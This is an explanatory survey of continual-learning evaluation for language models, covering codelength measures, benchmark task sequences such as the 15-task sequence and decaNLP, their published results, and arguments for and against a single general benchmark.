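The extra supervised training hardly changed BERT's final F1 but cut its codelength by 69%. With this training, BERT scored 62.9 F1 before seeing any SQuAD examples. Final F1 and codelength can rank models differently. ELMo with the extra training has a much shorter codelength than BERT without it, although ELMo's final F1 is 4.2 points lower.

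SQuAD was held out of the extra training. The result shows that earlier training on related tasks can make a new dataset much quicker to learn, even though the final F1 score barely reflects this. Yogatama and colleagues mixed those tasks together, so the result does not show that a model trained on them one after another would keep the advantage. Given how quickly BERT forgot SQuAD, training in sequence might well have produced a smaller benefit.

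### Problems with codelength

Part of the improvement comes from having already learned the form of the answer. Without the extra training, BERT started SQuAD with an untrained final layer, whose predictions were worse than the uniform code, so Yogatama and colleagues used the uniform code for the first 10,000 examples. With the extra training, the final layer had already learned to pick out a stretch of text, and the uniform code was not needed. They call this a major reason for the shorter code and compare it to learning what a question-answering task is.

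The same thing can happen in the four-label example. If learner A had already known the answer format and assigned a probability of 0.9 to the first correct label, its code would have been 0.61 bits long instead of 1.46, with no change in its later predictions. Knowing the format helps on a new task, but it is a much narrower advantage than knowing more about language. Comparing the two models when both start with a trained final layer would help to separate these advantages.

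The order of the examples also affects codelength, because a few informative examples at the start can shorten the code for everything that follows. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, note that codelength can vary a lot with the ordering when the dataset is small, and they average over many samples of the data to reduce this variation.

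A model that starts slowly may also take a long time to catch up. If learners A and B continued to assign probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 to the correct labels, B would save about 0.08 bits per example and need 18 more examples to overtake A. Blier and Ollivier saw this with a large image classifier. After 1,000 examples it predicted better than the uniform code, but its total codelength was worse until about 5,000. One remedy is to switch to whichever model predicts best at each stage. Yogatama and colleagues mention this option but do not use it.

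Which model performs best can depend on the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues compared three layers of ELMo for identifying parts of speech. The lowest layer gave the shortest code with 461 examples but the longest with 474,838, when its code was about 75% longer than the middle layer's.

They proposed surplus description length as an alternative. The researcher first chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and then adds up only the loss above that level:

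Surplus = Σ max(0, loss after i examples − ε)

Once the learner reaches the target, more examples don't change the result. If there are too few examples to reach the target, the calculation gives only a lower bound, as it did for all three layers with 461 examples. The drawbacks are that someone has to choose ε and that a learner gets no credit for doing better than the target.

Codelength also leaves out the size of the model and the resources used to train it, as Yogatama and colleagues acknowledge. Alice and Bob both start with the pretrained network, so its weights don't have to be sent. At 32 bits each, BERT's 110 million weights would take about 3.5 million kilobits, compared with 102.4 kilobits for the SQuAD labels. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a full description of the data would have to include the learner. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual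 Learning* (2024), which uses codelength as the objective in continual learning, ignores the length of the learner's description when methods differ by only a few lines of code, but says that it should count when they are very different.

Evaluations of continual learning have good reason not to count earlier knowledge against a model, since the aim is to find out how much that knowledge helps. The two versions of BERT make a fair comparison because they are the same size. Results from a much larger model would be harder to interpret alongside BERT's, since it might learn faster simply because of its size.

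### Related measures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied similar measures to newer language models, often to answer a different question. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to know whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, teaches a model something new or brings out an ability it already had. They take the codelength from the first pass through the training data and subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

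Excess description length = L − N × (final model's average loss on test examples)

If learners A and B above continued to need 0.15 and 0.07 bits per new example, their excess description lengths would be about 0.85 and 2.5 bits. A higher figure means that the model learned more from the training examples, so a lower figure does not indicate a better model. A model that could already do the task would have both a short code and a low excess.

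Donoway and colleagues also recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, because a model usually learns the answer format early and quickly, which can obscure slower progress on the task itself. Their measure still depends on the order of the examples and the training procedure.

*Bits That Count* applies excess description length to several families of language models, on tasks that include arithmetic and reading comprehension. Eliciting an ability a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough for a model to reach much of its best performance. A short codelength is therefore ambiguous evidence of fast learning, because the model may have had little left to learn.

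Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract the final model's loss on the training examples instead, so they need no test set. In image classification, the result tracked the gap between training and test performance, with correlations above 0.9. The test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the finding does not extend to new tasks.

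Other measures compare tasks or data rather than models. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on 30 specialised tasks with between 50 and 5,000 examples of each. Accuracy on some tasks improved with only 50 examples, while on others it barely changed until the model had many more. They measured the area under each accuracy curve, rescaled so that the score before training was 0 and the best attainable score was 1. This suits their aim of predicting how many examples a developer needs to label, but it removes any head start, so the version of BERT that began SQuAD at 62.9 F1 would begin at 0.

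Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the area between the loss curve and the final loss to estimate how much learnable structure a dataset contains. Unlike Yogatama and colleagues, they account for the amount of computation used, by looking for the shortest combined description of model and data within a fixed limit. They found that data with more of this structure tended to help models on unfamiliar tasks, but warn that it does not guarantee success on any particular task.

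*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures how efficiently language models learn facts, accounting for how often each fact appears in the training text. Models of different sizes did about equally well on common facts, but larger models were better at learning rare ones. A single average over all facts could hide this difference.

Language models can also learn from text in their input without changing their weights. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) tests a model trained only on artificial data by giving it Wikipedia text in six languages. The model's prediction loss fell from 8 bits per byte at the start to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. This is close to the original idea of codelength. The results for different languages are not directly comparable because a character takes one byte in English and three in Hindi or Chinese.

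*EvaLearn* (2025) gives models sequences of seven related problems and fits a straight line to their accuracy from the first position to the seventh. The slope measures how quickly they improve. In one version, the model sees its earlier answers with detailed feedback before attempting the next problem. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored similarly when they solved the problems separately, at 54.3% and 55.7%, but with feedback o3-mini's score rose to 64.8% and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 46.4%.

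## Task sequences assembled from existing text datasets

Most text benchmarks for continual learning reuse datasets built for ordinary training and testing. Some divide one dataset into several tasks, and others arrange several datasets in sequence. These sequences detect forgetting well but provide weak evidence about performance on tasks outside them. On the most widely used long sequence, a system that shares nothing between its tasks scores higher than a multi-task model.

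### One dataset divided into tasks

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Sentence Embedding Alignment for Lifelong Relation Extraction*, built two task sequences for relation detection, in which a model reads a sentence and identifies how two things in it are related, such as a city and its country. To make Lifelong FewRel, they took a dataset with 80 relations and averaged the word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) for each relation's name. They then used K-means clustering to sort the relations into 10 groups of similar ones, and each group became a task. Lifelong SimpleQuestions has 20 tasks, made in the same way from questions that each involve a single relation in a database.

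These are average accuracies in per cent at the end of each sequence:

| Method | Lifelong FewRel | Lifelong SimpleQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 20.8 | 56.9 |
| EWC | 30.2 | 59.0 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 59.8 | 79.6 |
| Simple replay | 62.0 | 80.8 |
| Replay with aligned embeddings | 67.3 | 82.4 |

Gradient episodic memory uses stored examples to block weight updates that would increase the loss on old tasks. Retraining on stored examples worked slightly better and took less computation. The method in the last row also tries to keep the model's internal representations of old sentences stable. It reached 56.6% on FewRel and 87.8% on SimpleQuestions over the whole test set, compared with 83.7% and 92.7% for the basic model trained on all the data at once.

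FewRel was originally a dataset for few-shot relation detection, but in the lifelong version the model trains on all 80 relations before the final test. The final score therefore does not measure how well the model handles new relations.

The way researchers divide a dataset can also determine whether there is any forgetting to measure. In *Towards Realistic Single-Task Continuous Learning Research for NER*, Payan, Merhav and colleagues (2021) studied named entity recognition (finding and classifying names and similar items in text). They split almost ten years of posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by date into five episodes, with labels for 28 types of entity. A model trained on the episodes in order scored 51.52 F1, and one trained on all of them at once scored 51.36. There was no forgetting for replay to reduce, and it lowered the score slightly, to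 51.12.

Payan and colleagues considered it unrealistic that the mix of entity types had barely changed over the decade. Annotators usually label an academic dataset all at once under fixed guidelines, whereas a company adds labels, revises its guidelines and stops paying for examples that its model already handles well. The team therefore resampled the posts to give each episode a different mix of entity types, removed blocks of code from the third episode onwards and included data structures only in the last two. Sequential training now scored 42.61, compared with 52.24 for training on everything at once, and replay raised this to 49.82. Without replay, the model stopped labelling code blocks.

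They report that the new mix varied about as much as a confidential industrial dataset, but outsiders can't check this. Their procedure has a setting that controls how similar the episodes are, so the amount of forgetting depends on the designers' choices as well as on the learning method.

### Five datasets in a row

De Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning*, put five existing classification datasets in sequence:

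| Dataset | Text | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | News articles | 4 topics |
| Yelp | Reviews | 5 ratings |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 5 ratings |
| DBpedia | Wikipedia articles | 14 categories |
| Yahoo Answers | Questions and answers | 10 topics |

Yelp and Amazon use the same five ratings, so there are 33 labels in total. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues sampled 115,000 training and 7,600 test examples from each dataset and chose four random orders for the datasets. BERT received each training example once, with nothing to identify its dataset, and chose among all 33 labels. The test therefore meets Farquhar and Gal's requirement of a shared output.

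Ordinary sequential training averaged 18.4% and replay averaged 57.8%. The best new method reached 70.6%, close to the 73.6% for multi-task training. The new method replayed a few stored examples at intervals. Before answering each test question, it also briefly retrained on the 32 stored examples most similar to that question.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also cite this result as evidence of positive transfer, because five models trained separately averaged only 60.7%. The comparison is poor evidence of transfer because that average includes an odd score of 30.5% on DBpedia, where multi-task training reached 95.9%. If the separate DBpedia model had matched that, the average would have been 73.8%, higher than the new method's. On the other four datasets, separate models were slightly better than multi-task training on average.

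### The 15-task sequence

In *Progressive Prompts*, Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023) considered a sequence of three to five tasks too short to be realistic. They added ten datasets to the original five. Four came from GLUE and five from SuperGLUE, both collections of language-understanding tests, and the tenth was a set of IMDB film reviews. The new tasks include deciding whether one sentence implies another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

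The sequence has three fixed orders and is run with 20, 200 or 1,000 training examples per class. The score is average accuracy, except on two tasks, which use an average of two measures. There is also a shorter sequence for T5, a language model that writes its answer as text. It consists of AG News, Amazon, DBpedia and Yahoo in three fixed orders, and later papers often call it the standard benchmark.

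Their method, Progressive Prompts, trains a soft prompt for each task and places it alongside the prompts from earlier tasks, which no longer change. The model receives the task's identity during both training and testing. With 1,000 examples per class, T5 gave these results on the 15 tasks:

| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 7.4 |
| Replay | 54.4 |
| LFPT5, one prompt with generated replay | 69.2 |
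| A separate prompt for each task | 77.0 |
| Progressive Prompts | 79.5 |
| Multi-task training | 76.3 |
| A separately trained model for each task | 78.1 |

Training a separate prompt for each task transfers nothing between tasks, yet it scores higher than multi-task training. Reusing earlier prompts adds only 2.5 points, and some of that gain may come from the greater total prompt length. Reuse helps more when data is scarce, adding 6.4 points with 20 examples per class.

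O-LoRA, introduced in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), removed the need for a task label at test time. It gives each task its own small set of low-rank weights and penalises overlap with the directions that earlier tasks used. At test time it adds all the sets together. It averaged 75.8% on the four-dataset sequence and 69.6% on the 15 tasks, compared with 80.0% and 76.5% for multi-task training.

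### How much room remains

Researchers continued to use both sequences in 2025 and 2026, and the gap to multi-task training has nearly disappeared:

| Method | Year | Four datasets (%) | 15 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 2023 | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| OLieRA | 2025 | 79.6 | 72.6 |
| SuRe with a slow learner | 2025 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| Latent-LoRA | 2026 | not tested | 79.9 |
| Multi-task training, as reported with O-LoRA | 2023 | 80.0 | 76.5 |

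OLieRA, the method in *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025), comes within 0.4 points of the reference on the short sequence. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) replays the examples the model predicts least well and averages the model's weights over time. Its evaluation uses 500 examples from each dataset, which gives a four-dataset average a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points, so a difference of 0.4 would mean little. On the 15 tasks, *Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) scored about three points above the multi-task reference, with less than one point of forgetting.

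Separate models already beat the reference on the 15 tasks, so it is not a true maximum. Because of memory limits, Razdaibiedina and colleagues also had to run multi-task training with batches of two examples, compared with eight in their other experiments. The smaller batches may have lowered its score. On the four datasets, though, the limit probably comes partly from the data. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that multi-task training scored 79.9% with a larger T5, almost the same as before. In the 2019 results, multi-task training reached 94% or more on AG News and DBpedia but only 58.8% on Amazon, where the model has to predict a review's exact star rating from its text.

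Other recent papers run the same tests on newer models. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) uses Qwen3-8B, *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3-4B, and *Merge before Forget* (2025) uses Llama models. *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (2025) uses T5 and LLaMA with the usual three short and three long task orders, while *JumpLoRA* (2026) still uses T5. *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) uses a similar sequence of 15 datasets. *Continual Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Program Memory* (2026) adds a three-task version.

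### Scoring well without generalising better

A method can do well on these sequences by recognising which dataset a text comes from. Latent-LoRA saves a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each task. It chooses between adapters by averaging the embeddings of the words in the input and comparing the result with the averages for each training dataset. These averages separate the datasets well enough to give the near-zero forgetting that Rahimi Azghan and colleagues report. The method solves the problem as posed, but its selector divides probability only among the tasks it was trained on, so a text from an unseen task would still go to one of the old adapters or a blend of them.

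Overlap between tasks also raises scores. In the 2019 experiments, ordinary sequential training left accuracy on Amazon at between 0% and 4.3% in three of the four task orders. In the remaining order, Yelp came immediately after Amazon, and accuracy on Amazon was 57.9%. Training on Yelp had kept the shared rating labels in use. Razdaibiedina and colleagues found that overlap can also help a model learn a later task. With 20 examples per class, a prompt previously trained on Yelp raised T5's score on Amazon to 54.9%, from 37.8% with a single prompt of the same total length. With the full training set, the gain was only 0.8 points.

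This is real transfer, but to another dataset with the same question and labels. The 15-task sequence contains four sentiment datasets and three for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Averaging over the three standard orders does not remove the effect of this overlap, because Yelp comes immediately before Amazon in all of them.

Researchers can also fit their settings to the test sequence. For O-LoRA, Wang, Chen and colleagues list different penalty strengths for different task orders and even for individual tasks. In one 15-task order, the main strength is 0.5 for the first eleven tasks and 5 for the last four. In another, it drops to 0.02 for the third task alone. Someone who had not yet seen the later tasks could not choose settings this way. Even with this tuning, O-LoRA's score varied from 64.8% to 72.3% across the three long orders, which is more than many of the differences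 between published methods.

Other papers tuned less. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tuned one setting on their first task order and used it for all four. *SPACE-LoRA* chose one learning rate on its first five tasks and kept it for every method and sequence length. These choices reduce the problem, although the tuning tasks still appear in the final test. Cha and Cho measured how much tuning on the test sequence inflates scores for images. For these text sequences, the practice is well documented but the size of its effect is less clear. It is also reasonable to suspect that the same problem builds up more slowly as researchers keep publishing whichever methods do best on the same few orders, but this effect has not been measured.

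The datasets are public, and language models are pretrained on large amounts of public text, so a model may have been trained on some test examples before the sequence begins. The labels for many official GLUE and SuperGLUE test sets are private, but Razdaibiedina and colleagues tested on the public validation sets, whose labels anyone can download. Earlier exposure could raise a model's scores on the sequence and make old tasks easier to retain. It could also raise the multi-task reference score, so its effect on the gap between the two scores is hard to predict. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone how much exposure occurred.

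### Why researchers keep using them

Fixed sequences need few resources, since the data is free to download and a run may need only 1,000 examples per class. They are also a clear test of forgetting. When ordinary sequential training scores 7.4% and multi-task training scores 76.3% on the same tasks, forgetting is almost certainly the cause of the gap. A method that cannot retain these tasks is unlikely to work on a more varied stream.

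The third advantage is that results can be compared directly across papers. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues kept the task selections and orders of earlier papers for this reason. A shared test can also expose unfair comparisons. Hazard and colleagues argue that earlier papers underestimated replay because they compared versions of it that were not told when a new task began with methods that were. When replay was given the same information, it was one of the strongest methods on the 15 tasks.

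The published scores are less comparable than they look. Razdaibiedina and colleagues ran the short T5 sequence with only 16 training examples per task. Several baseline scores in the O-LoRA paper match those runs exactly, including 75.1% for Progressive Prompts and 70.0% for separately trained models, and the 2025 paper on OLieRA repeats both figures. Hazard and colleagues, who say they follow the O-LoRA set-up, use 5,000 training examples. The O-LoRA paper's LFPT5 scores are also exactly 20 points higher than those in *Progressive Prompts* for every order of the short sequence. For Progressive Prompts on the 15 tasks, it lists 78.0%, 77.7% and 77.9%, but Razdaibiedina and colleagues reported those scores for BERT on five datasets. Their T5 scores on the 15 tasks were between 79.1% and 79.8%.

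Metric names can mislead because papers define them differently. *Continual Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Program Memory* calculates average accuracy after every task and then averages those results, instead of using only the final scores. *JumpLoRA* defines forward transfer as the score on a task just after training on it minus the score of a model trained on that task alone. This does not measure ability on a task before the model trains on it.

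### A held-out test after four datasets

Wang, Chen and colleagues added a test outside the sequence. They took LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and trained it first on many tasks described in words (instruction tuning), then on one order of the four-dataset sequence. They tested the resulting model on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on 57 subjects such as law, history and physics, where guessing would score 25%. The model received no examples of MMLU questions.

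| Model | MMLU (%) | Four training datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA-7B | 34.4 | not tested |
| After instruction tuning | 37.5 | not tested |
| Then trained in sequence, one set of low-rank weights | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| Then trained in sequence, a new set for each task | 28.6 | 33.1 |
| Then trained in sequence with O-LoRA | 33.6 | 76.8 |

O-LoRA preserved much more of the model's general ability than the other two methods did, but the model still lost 3.9 points while learning the four datasets and ended slightly below the original LLaMA-7B. On business questions, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 38.7%.

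The other two methods rank in opposite order in the two columns. Adding a new set of weights for each task gave the worst result on the training datasets but a better MMLU score than using a single set. Of these two, a researcher relying on average accuracy on the sequence would have chosen the method that harmed MMLU performance more. This is a small experiment on the short sequence, so it does not establish how the 15-task sequence would affect MMLU.

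### Sequences with known helpful and harmful tasks

When a task sequence is a random collection of datasets, it is unclear how much the earlier tasks should help with a later one. In *Towards Robust and Efficient Continual Language Learning*, Fisch, Rannen-Triki and colleagues (2023) measured this before building their sequences. They gathered 55 English-language tasks and, for each of 1,757 pairs, trained a small T5 on one task and then the other. They chose many of these pairs because related pairs had shown large effects, so the results do not represent pairs in general.

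To measure learning speed, they recorded the lowest loss reached so far on the new task and calculated the area under that curve for up to 10,000 weight updates, on a logarithmic scale. A smaller area means faster learning. If A is the area for a method, A(direct) the area when training starts from the original pretrained model, and L the smallest possible area, then:

Relative gain = [A(direct) − A] / [A(direct) − L]

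For instance, if direct training gives an area of 4, the method gives an area of 3, and L is 0, the relative gain is 25%. A negative value means that earlier training slowed the model's learning.

Some tasks helped with most others. After training on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, the gain was above 5% in 73% of the cases tried. Training on a mathematics dataset usually hurt, with a gain below −5% in 70% of cases.

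Fisch and colleagues used the pair results to build 128 sequences of three tasks. In each, they already knew whether the first and second tasks helped, harmed or hardly affected learning of the third when used alone. These are median relative gains on the third task, in per cent, for four of the eight types of sequence:

| Effect of first task | Effect of second task | Always continue from the latest model | Choose a starting model | Best choice in hindsight |
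|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 42.7 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Helpful | Harmful | −2.4 | 11.8 | 13.9 |
| Harmful | Helpful | 12.0 | 11.8 | 15.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −24.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Always continuing from the latest model worked well when the second task was helpful, but a harmful second task cancelled the benefit of a helpful first one. The alternative was to save a copy of the model after each task and use a small classifier to predict which copy would be the best starting point. If none looked promising, training restarted from the original pretrained model. Fisch and colleagues trained this classifier on different task families from those in the final test, which avoids the direct overlap between tuning and testing in the standard sequences.

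They deliberately left forgetting out of their benchmark, and they tested only one model and one way of passing on knowledge, through the starting weights. The third task is new to the model, but the score covers the period when the model trains on it. This mattered because some models that scored better before training then improved more slowly. The original forward transfer metric would have recorded only their early lead.

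## The call for one general benchmark

By 2020, researchers had assembled several task sequences from existing text datasets, but continual learning in NLP still had no standard test. In a survey that year, Biesialska and colleagues called for comprehensive benchmarks and for ways to measure generalisation to new tasks. A benchmark can meet either demand without the other, by covering many kinds of task but testing a model only on those it has trained on, or by including new tasks from a single subject.

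### The survey and its sources

None of the well-established datasets in continual learning involved language, so NLP researchers adapted datasets made for other purposes. Biesialska and colleagues cite Farquhar and Gal, who complained that earlier work often presented incomplete evaluations and relied on dedicated datasets or environments, which are not "general, one-size-fits-all benchmarks". They cite a 2019 review by Parisi and colleagues, who observed that performance often falls on more complex test data because most methods only suit simple, controlled conditions. They also cite Yogatama and colleagues' objection that new language datasets were too easy, and conclude that NLP needs harder datasets, and metrics that measure how well models generalise to "new, unseen tasks".

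Their overview of major datasets for multi-task and continual learning in NLP lists five resources. Only Lifelong FewRel and Lifelong SimpleQuestions are task sequences, which a researcher could have used to measure forgetting without designing a new test, and both cover only relation detection. XCOPA tests reasoning about cause and effect in 11 languages. WebText and C4 are large collections of web pages for pretraining language models and contain no labelled tasks.

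Farquhar and Gal wrote that specialised datasets are useful for subfields but cannot serve as an overall benchmark. Their examples were CORe50, for recognising objects, and a control environment based on the video game StarCraft. They called other evaluations misleading because of the design of tests such as Permuted MNIST. The survey combines the two points in one sentence, which makes it sound as if the evaluations were incomplete because the datasets were specialised.

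Farquhar and Gal wrote their five requirements "rather than propose a single benchmark which risks being overly narrow", and none of the five concerns unseen tasks. Under their definition of continual learning, a model only has to do well on the tasks in its training sequence. The call for new tasks comes mainly from Yogatama and colleagues, who wanted models to adapt to them quickly.

### Breadth without unseen tasks

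*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) combines ten public datasets into a benchmark called decaNLP. The tasks include translation, summarisation, turning questions into database queries, and tracking what customers want when they book a restaurant. Each task is written as a question about a text, such as "What is the translation from English to German?", so one model can attempt them all. McCann and colleagues trained on all ten tasks at once, but later researchers also used them in sequence.

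Although decaNLP is broad, its overall score, the decaScore, comes almost entirely from tasks on which the model has trained. McCann and colleagues tested generalisation separately, and those results don't count towards the decaScore. They tested their model on new datasets for familiar tasks, without further training. It scored 62% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 82.1% and 80.8% on labelling Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They also trained it further on two new tasks, English-to-Czech translation and named entity recognition, where it learned faster and finished with better results than a model that started from random weights.

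One of the ten datasets, QA-ZRE, has test questions about types of fact that do not appear in the training examples. One network scored 19.9 F1 on it after training on this dataset alone and 31.7 after training on all ten. The test is narrow, and a new type of fact is a smaller change than a new task, but the score provides evidence about generalisation that the other nine do not. The study by Hu and colleagues was also narrow, covering only robot manipulation, but it included held-out tasks.

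### Why researchers might want a shared test

The plainest advantage of a general benchmark is that it makes results easier to compare. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises general benchmarks, but its history of the practice contains a good argument for shared ones. Before a US government programme released a common database for face recognition in the 1990s, few developers had reported results on the same images, so nobody could make an informed comparison. Continual learning in NLP has a milder version of this problem, since papers that use the same datasets often differ in training set sizes and metrics.

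A shared test also stops researchers from choosing whichever data suits their method. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, found that the choice of benchmark tasks could significantly change the relative performance of algorithms. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) cites evidence that even modest changes to a set of tasks can produce a different winner when researchers compare many models.

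However, if everyone agreed on one benchmark, the ranking of methods would depend just as much on the tasks. Every paper would use the same ones, so a method that happened to suit them would lead in every paper. Dehghani and colleagues warn that benchmarks can bias a field's progress in this way, because each one reflects a view of what is important.

The third argument is that a varied test exposes brittle methods. Elastic weight consolidation performed very well on Split MNIST with separate outputs for each task but failed with a shared output. A standard suite that included both versions would have revealed this weakness from the start. This is a good reason to test under several conditions, but a dedicated benchmark can do that too.

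### Applications with different constraints

Farquhar and Gal doubted that one benchmark could represent applications as different as these:

- A hospital refines a diagnostic system that another hospital has trained, but the first hospital's patient data cannot leave the building.
- A wind turbine's safety system forecasts wind speed an hour ahead to decide whether to shut down, and wind patterns change with the seasons.
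- An advertising system receives too much data to keep.
- A Mars rover has to adapt to new ground while remaining able to drive on the old kind.

A benchmark's designers have to decide, for example, whether methods may store old examples. Replay will probably do well if they allow storage, though the second hospital may be unable to use it. Forbidding storage may exclude the best method for the turbine, whose operator has no obvious reason to delete old wind measurements. The designers could report results under both rules, but this would produce two rankings instead of one.

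The range of possible set-ups has widened since 2020. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, point out that classical methods learn during a training stage before deployment and store what they learn in the model's weights. Newer systems may also adapt while in use, or keep what they learn in an external memory or a library of reusable skills. It is hard to set one limit on storage or computation that is fair to all of these systems.

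### What a total score can hide

The decaScore is the sum of decaNLP's ten measures, each of which runs from 0 to 100, so the maximum is 1,000. A point counts the same on every measure, which is itself a weighting, although McCann and colleagues used a plain sum to avoid having to choose one. Even a good system scores far below 100 on some measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of a translation or summary with a human-written reference.

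They trained the same network in two ways, either on all ten tasks from the beginning or on SQuAD alone before moving to all ten. These are the validation scores:

| Task | Measure | All tasks from the start | SQuAD first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | F1 | 70.8 | 74.3 | +3.5 |
| English-to-German translation | BLEU | 16.1 | 13.7 | −2.4 |
| Summarisation | ROUGE | 23.9 | 24.6 | +0.7 |
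| Sentence inference (MNLI) | Accuracy | 70.5 | 69.2 | −1.3 |
| Sentiment | Accuracy | 86.2 | 86.4 | +0.2 |
| Who did what to whom (QA-SRL) | F1 | 75.8 | 77.6 | +1.8 |
| Fact extraction (QA-ZRE) | F1 | 28.0 | 34.7 | +6.7 |
| Restaurant dialogue | Exact match | 80.6 | 84.1 | +3.5 |
| Database queries | Exact match | 62.0 | 58.7 | −3.3 |
| Pronoun resolution | Accuracy | 48.8 | 48.4 | −0.4 |
| **decaScore** | Sum | **562.7** | **571.7** | **+9.0** |

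Starting with SQuAD gives the higher total but makes translation and database queries noticeably worse. Translation loses about 15% of a score that had already fallen well below the 25.5 the same network reached when trained on translation alone. The model with the lower decaScore is therefore better for anyone who needs either ability.

The scores are also based on very different numbers of examples. The pronoun task has only 82 validation questions, so one more correct answer raises that score by 1.2 points. On MNLI, which has 20,000 validation examples, the same gain takes about 240 more correct answers.

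Using accuracy for every task would not fully solve this, because tasks differ in how much accuracy they need. Raji and colleagues quote an example from Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher: 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat might need 99% or more.

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) cites evidence that the leading systems on a benchmark may owe their position to a few unusual tasks, and that the ranking can change with the kind of mean used. Suppose one model scores 90 and 10 on two tasks, while another scores 60 and 30. The first has the higher ordinary average (50 against 45), but the second has the higher geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores' product (about 42 against 30).

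Publishing the score for each task, as McCann and colleagues did, lets readers see these trade-offs. The problem is therefore ranking models by a single number, and researchers can share a test without doing that.

### No finite set covers every task

Raji and colleagues make a more fundamental objection, comparing general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through an odd assortment of rooms, including one for carrots, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

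Raji and colleagues argue that the tasks in well-known benchmarks are similarly arbitrary. GLUE's designers started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then removed some because of licensing problems, complicated formats or a lack of room for improvement. The remaining tasks are all in English, and four of them involve inference. Raji and colleagues accept that such a collection can show whether a model performs well across its tasks, but deny that this amounts to general language understanding. They think adding tasks would not fix the problem, just as adding rooms would not fix the museum. They recommend benchmarks with a clearly defined purpose, along with methods such as error analysis and tests that probe particular weaknesses.

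This argument is strong against treating a high total score as proof of general ability, but weaker against a shared test meant only to compare methods under the same conditions. It also applies to held-out tasks, since a model that succeeds on five of them may fail on a sixth. Designers can partly address this by defining a range of tasks and drawing the held-out ones from it, so the results support a conclusion about that range.

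### A broader language benchmark in 2021

The most direct response to the survey was *Towards a robust experimental framework and benchmark for lifelong language learning*, by Hussain, Holla and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. It cites the survey's point about the shortage of datasets and sets four conditions for general lifelong learning. A model must learn several different tasks, generalise to unseen tasks without task labels, train on a stream of data without free access to earlier data, and stay within a memory limit.

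Hussain and colleagues thought the 2019 sequence of five text datasets came closest to a general benchmark, but they objected to making the model choose one label from all the datasets combined. A news article can be about politics and also have a negative tone. When the model trains on a new dataset, the loss penalises it for assigning probability to labels from the old ones, even if they fit the text. With a separate output for each dataset, BERT averaged 72.7%, about one percentage point below multi-task training. They therefore attribute almost all the forgetting on this benchmark to its design.

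The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The system has to know which dataset a test example comes from to pick the right output, and the original benchmark does not provide this information. As with Split MNIST, the result may mainly show how much easier the problem is when the task is known.

Their alternative, Degree-of-Belief, turns every task into deciding whether a statement about a text is true. For example, the model might see two sentences containing the same word, along with a statement that the word has the same sense in both. The wording of the statements varies to make it harder for the model to recognise a task by a fixed phrase. A single true-or-false output can cover tasks as different as tagging parts of speech and rating reviews, but not writing text or searching for documents.

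Hussain and colleagues built 13 task sequences, which they call streams. The standard stream has five tasks: yes-or-no questions about a passage, part-of-speech tagging, word senses, relation detection and Yelp ratings. They tried all 120 possible orders and chose the hardest. Other streams have more tasks or more training examples, or move between languages, types of text, or levels of linguistic complexity.

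They measured final average accuracy, forgetting and intransigence, and added a metric called the area under the lifelong test curve. To calculate it, they tested the model on all the tasks in the stream after every 500 training examples and tracked the average accuracy throughout training. A model that learns early and retains what it learns scores higher than one that only does well at the end. These are the results on the standard stream, averaged over five runs:

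| Method | Area under test curve | Forgetting | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 60.95 | 12.78 | 68.26 |
| Replay | 62.81 | 4.35 | 76.21 |
| A-GEM | 61.27 | 6.93 | 74.30 |
| MbPA++ | 62.93 | 4.21 | 76.45 |
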